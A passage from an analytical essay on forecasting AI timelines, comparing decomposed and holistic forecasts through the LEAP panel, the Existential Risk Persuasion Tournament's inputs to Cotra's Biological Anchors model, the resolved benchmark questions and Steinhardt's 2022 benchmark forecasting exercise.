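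AI forecasters could make holistic forecasts much cheaper to collect, but their track record comes from ordinary questions that resolve soon. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the types on which researchers still need to test AI forecasters. Almost every question in a chain of probabilities is conditional.

### How far the developers are from the panel

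People who run AI companies expect much earlier dates than the LEAP experts, whose medians imply about a 20% chance of their milestone by 2039. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, down from the five to ten years he had given in August 2025. In November 2026, according to *Digg*, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

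Different definitions again explain part of the gap. Legg's "minimal" version is presumably easier to reach than an AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is at least as demanding, so definitions can't explain the whole gap.

In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the employees who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how they expected it to improve.

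Developers see unreleased models and internal measurements, so there is good reason to take the dates they predict seriously. They also have money and reputations at stake, and people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to work at AI companies. Their record is mixed. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. According to Faisal's account of METR's tests, models still fell short of people on work that requires judgment nearly a year after that date.

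LEAP's first waves found no systematic difference between the forecasts of people in industry and those of other experts. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at one of five leading AI companies, too few to show whether people inside those companies forecast differently.

The AI Futures Model's forecasters made predictions closer to the developers' than to the panel's. They used a decomposed model and several trend lines, but they also had newer evidence when they made their November forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so the gap may narrow when the institute next asks the panel for a date.

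## The same forecasters asked for the parts and the whole: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI Futures team and the LEAP panel differ in too many ways for the gap between their dates to show much about the effect of splitting a forecast into parts. It would be better to ask the same people to forecast both the parts and the whole. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to doing this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it ran from June to October 2022.

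### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate change or existential risk in general. They answered questions about threats to humanity and about nearer-term trends, such as the cost of training AI. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them with a team and revised them. Each team also wrote up its members' arguments.

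The institute wanted to reward accuracy but couldn't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts. For questions about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast, and closer predictions score better. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring can't detect a bias that the whole group shares, because anyone who knows the group's views will score well. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the institute on a series of posts about the results, notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by better predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They may simply have known one another's views from earlier discussions.

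Taking part required far more work than a 12-minute survey. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute offered money for persuading others.

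### Their components in Cotra's model

Three of the questions resembled components of Biological Anchors: the computing cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computation, and how much less compute it would take to train an image classifier to a fixed standard. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left her compute requirement unchanged.

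| Component | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

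(Cotra's figure for operations per dollar is her 2022 revision.)

The model then gave these probabilities that developers could afford the training compute for transformative AI:

| By | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' medians | Their most aggressive inputs | Their most conservative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
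| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

(Another post in the series gives 2080 instead of 2090. The model's probability is 35% for 2070, and a straight line from there to 60% in 2100 reaches 50% in 2088, so 2090 fits better.)

Hadshar treats the last two columns as a 90% range. Those columns combine the extreme values of every component, so the true 90% range is narrower unless the components' errors are strongly correlated.

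The forty-year delay arises partly because the superforecasters started from a much cheaper training run than Cotra did, and partly because her model limits the total gain from algorithms. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, and their growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms multiply to 2.0x a year, only slightly below the 2.1x to 2.5x from hers. But for the medium-horizon anchor, the limit on algorithmic gains is three orders of magnitude, which the superforecasters' rate would reach in 16 years. After that, only spending and hardware keep growing, at a combined 1.3x a year with their inputs and 1.7x with Cotra's. This fits Hadshar's finding that spending growth made the most difference, and that slowing the superforecasters' algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7 barely changed the result.

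Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's tool, which derives its compute requirement from scaling laws. The median was 2036 with Epoch AI's default settings, 2065 with the superforecasters' forecasts of spending and algorithms, and 2052 with the experts' forecasts.

So the superforecasters' views imply a date of 2090 in one model and 2065 in the other. The 25-year difference comes mostly from things they never estimated, above all the compute requirement. Calling either date the superforecasters' decomposed forecast is misleading, because other people supplied some of the parts and the rule for combining them.

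### What they said when asked directly

According to the posts, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs. When a survey after the tournament asked the superforecasters for that probability, their median answer was 3.75%.

The two figures measure different things, though. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, while Cotra's model estimates when developers can afford a training run. A superforecaster could accept both numbers if she thought affordable compute had only an 11% chance of leading to such growth by 2070. Such a low chance is plausible, since regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of robots could hold the economy back. Hadshar also warns that participants probably wouldn't have accepted the model's assumptions.

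The tournament and the survey asked about advanced AI in several other ways. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

| Direct question | Experts | Superforecasters | Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the first "advanced AI" | 2046 | 2060 | about 2090 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 45.5% | 20.5% | 20% |
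| The same, by 2100 | 85% | 75% | 60% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 25% | 13% | 35% |
| Growth above 15% in a year, by 2070 (survey) | 16% | 3.75% | 35% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as much as such AI would.

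The same people's decomposed forecast is thirty years later than their holistic one, about the same, or much earlier, depending on which holistic question it is compared with. The 13% for AGI is probably the fairest comparison, because that definition is closest to Cotra's, and it is still well below 35%. But a straight line between the two Bostrom forecasts gives 42% for 2070. Changing the wording of the holistic question changed the answer more than switching to a decomposed forecast did.

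Unlike the tournament, the survey also offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people may have answered after ChatGPT launched. If the launch had any effect, it should have raised their probabilities. Only about 32 superforecasters had answered each component question, while 78 took the survey, but the model's result was the same when it included only those who did both.

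Some of the survey answers contradict each other. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the second period contains the first. The experts gave 16% and 10%. A compute model at least can't produce this kind of contradiction, because its probability never falls as the deadline moves later.

### How the components have turned out

The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million. At the 2.5x annual growth rate Genewein and colleagues use, the largest run of 2024 would have cost about $150 million, over four times the forecast.

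Their longer-range forecasts look worse. Starting from $35 million and doubling every 8.4 years, the cost of a run would reach about $300 million in 2050. With growth of 2.5x a year, costs would have passed that level in 2025. Cotra and Piper (2023) report in *Language models surprised us* that both groups expected only $100 million to $180 million for 2030. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill has since reached more than fifty times the higher figure, though it also covers serving customers.

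Superforecasters underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, though this should have been easier to forecast because they could look up current prices. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* uses an estimate of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, six times the 7 × 10¹⁷ that superforecasters expected for 2024. Hadshar notes that Epoch AI's estimate was outside the superforecasters' 90% range by 2023. The question was about retail prices, and large companies pay a third to half as much, so the real error was perhaps a factor of two or three. Some participants used old data and forecast prices higher than those already available.

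Multiplying the spending the superforecasters forecast by the operations per dollar they forecast gives a largest training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. At the growth rates they forecast, the largest run would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably passed that level already.

The next table compares their growth rates with recent measurements:

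| Component | Superforecasters' yearly factor | Recent measured factor | Share of the total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.09 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.18 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.54 | 3.0 | 38% |

(The shares are on a logarithmic scale.)

These rates aren't strictly comparable. The first two forecasts cover 2024 to 2050, and spending can't grow 2.5x a year for that long, because by about 2040 a single training run would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. The algorithms question was about image classifiers, but the measured rate is for language models. The forecasts could prove less wrong over the full period than they look now. But so far all three errors are in the same direction, so multiplying the components has made the total error larger than any one of them.

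Discussion didn't correct the largest error. A commenter on Cotra and Piper's article noted that, according to the tournament's full report, experts first forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after talking. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. On this question the experts would have been more accurate if they had kept their first answers.

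### The questions that have resolved

By mid 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Three concerned scores on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

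| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised every score, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500, but those figures exaggerate the error. The Olympiad question, like the LEAP questions that resolved early, also exaggerates it somewhat, though both groups clearly expected too little progress.

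Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts in the field expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

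Individual participants from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Like the study of energy costs, this result favours using data but doesn't test whether splitting a question into parts helps. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. AI benchmarks are neither, and the institute's summary doesn't include separate scores for the rules on those questions.

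### Would splitting have helped them?

Suppose a superforecaster had predicted the 2024 MMLU score in steps. She would have estimated the cost of the largest training run, the number of operations a dollar buys and the progress in algorithms, then predicted the score of a model with that much effective compute. We know roughly what most superforecasters would have estimated for those three inputs, and all of those figures were too low. Her predicted score would have been too low as well, unless she greatly overestimated how quickly scores rise with compute.

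A possible reason appears in the teams' written arguments. One team reasoned from the Chinchilla study that a shortage of text would keep models small, and concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from early 2022. Someone who believed this would forecast both low spending and low benchmark scores, so the two forecasts would reflect the same belief even if they were asked for separately.

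Others had tried to use a trend but chose a bad one. A 2018 OpenAI article reported that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. One team calculated that at this pace a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies' budgets, and saw that actual costs were far lower than the trend implied. Another noted that costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years. Many forecasters therefore multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. A later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, so growth had continued, but more slowly than the 2018 article claimed.

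Splitting the question would at least have made the errors easier to spot, if someone had checked. A colleague who saw 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in a spreadsheet could have compared it with a price list. But in the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, although Google's Minerva model had just reached 50%. Many apparently hadn't heard of Minerva, and knowing its score would have improved their forecasts more than any breakdown of the question.

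### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

A small exercise from the same summer did use several methods on the same AI benchmarks. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes how a machine-learning research group spent an hour forecasting the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. For each benchmark, the group listed ways models might improve and guessed how many points each would add. It also extended the past trend, allowing for a slowdown in progress.

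| Method | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Add up likely improvements | 71% | 79% |
| Extend the trend at full speed | 85% | 82% |
| Extend the trend, but slow it down | 71% | 78% |
| Steinhardt's final forecast | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind forecasters at the time | 64% | 72.5% |
| Actual score | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Splitting the question and using the slowed trend gave almost identical forecasts on both benchmarks. Both were more accurate than the forecasts from Hypermind, a prediction platform that didn't require forecasters to break the question down. But the public forecasting site Metaculus didn't require this either, and its median forecast for MATH was 74%, about as accurate as Steinhardt's. So the Hypermind forecasters probably made larger errors because of what they knew, rather than because they didn't split the question.

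The trend figures for MMLU in the table start from the record at the time, 67.5%. Steinhardt started from 74.2%, the score a model would get by combining the strengths of the two best existing ones. Adding the slowed trend gave 85%, the most accurate MMLU estimate anyone in the group produced. This method combines one component with a trend, and it may count some progress twice, since combining earlier advances helped produce the trend. We can't tell from a single benchmark whether the method is good or the estimate was accurate by luck.

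The decomposed forecast for MATH was also right partly by luck. The group expected the largest gain, around eight points, to come from a better way of choosing among many sampled answers. Researchers found one, but they used training data that the question's rules excluded. Steinhardt (2023) estimates that about eight points came from training on worked solutions and seven from a bigger model with more data, both well above what the group had forecast. Because the parts were added, an overestimate of one could offset underestimates of others. In the tournament's compute forecasts, by contrast, all the errors were in the same direction.

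Extending a trend isn't reliable by itself, either. Continuing the trend at its full rate overestimated the MATH score by 15 points, and the group had to judge how much to slow it down. A year earlier, the same method would have underestimated the score. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted about 13% on MATH for June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. The best published score had stayed at about 7% from the benchmark's release until the Minerva paper came out one day before the deadline, so a trend line drawn just before the paper came out would have been flat.

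Holistic forecasts of benchmarks have since improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast in a later survey was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Forecasters may have improved without changing their method, by learning from the earlier surprises how fast scores can rise.

Unlike the tournament, Steinhardt's exercise has complete breakdowns by the forecasters themselves and answers to score them against. But it covers only two questions, and the same few people produced every estimate within an hour, so the estimates could easily have influenced one another. Nobody wrote down a holistic forecast before the brainstorming began. The tournament had many more people and questions, and the institute could score participants' holistic forecasts of MATH and MMLU, but it never asked them to derive those benchmark scores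 from their own forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. A direct test would have to ask for that derivation under fair conditions, with enough benchmarks that one surprise like Minerva couldn't decide the result.
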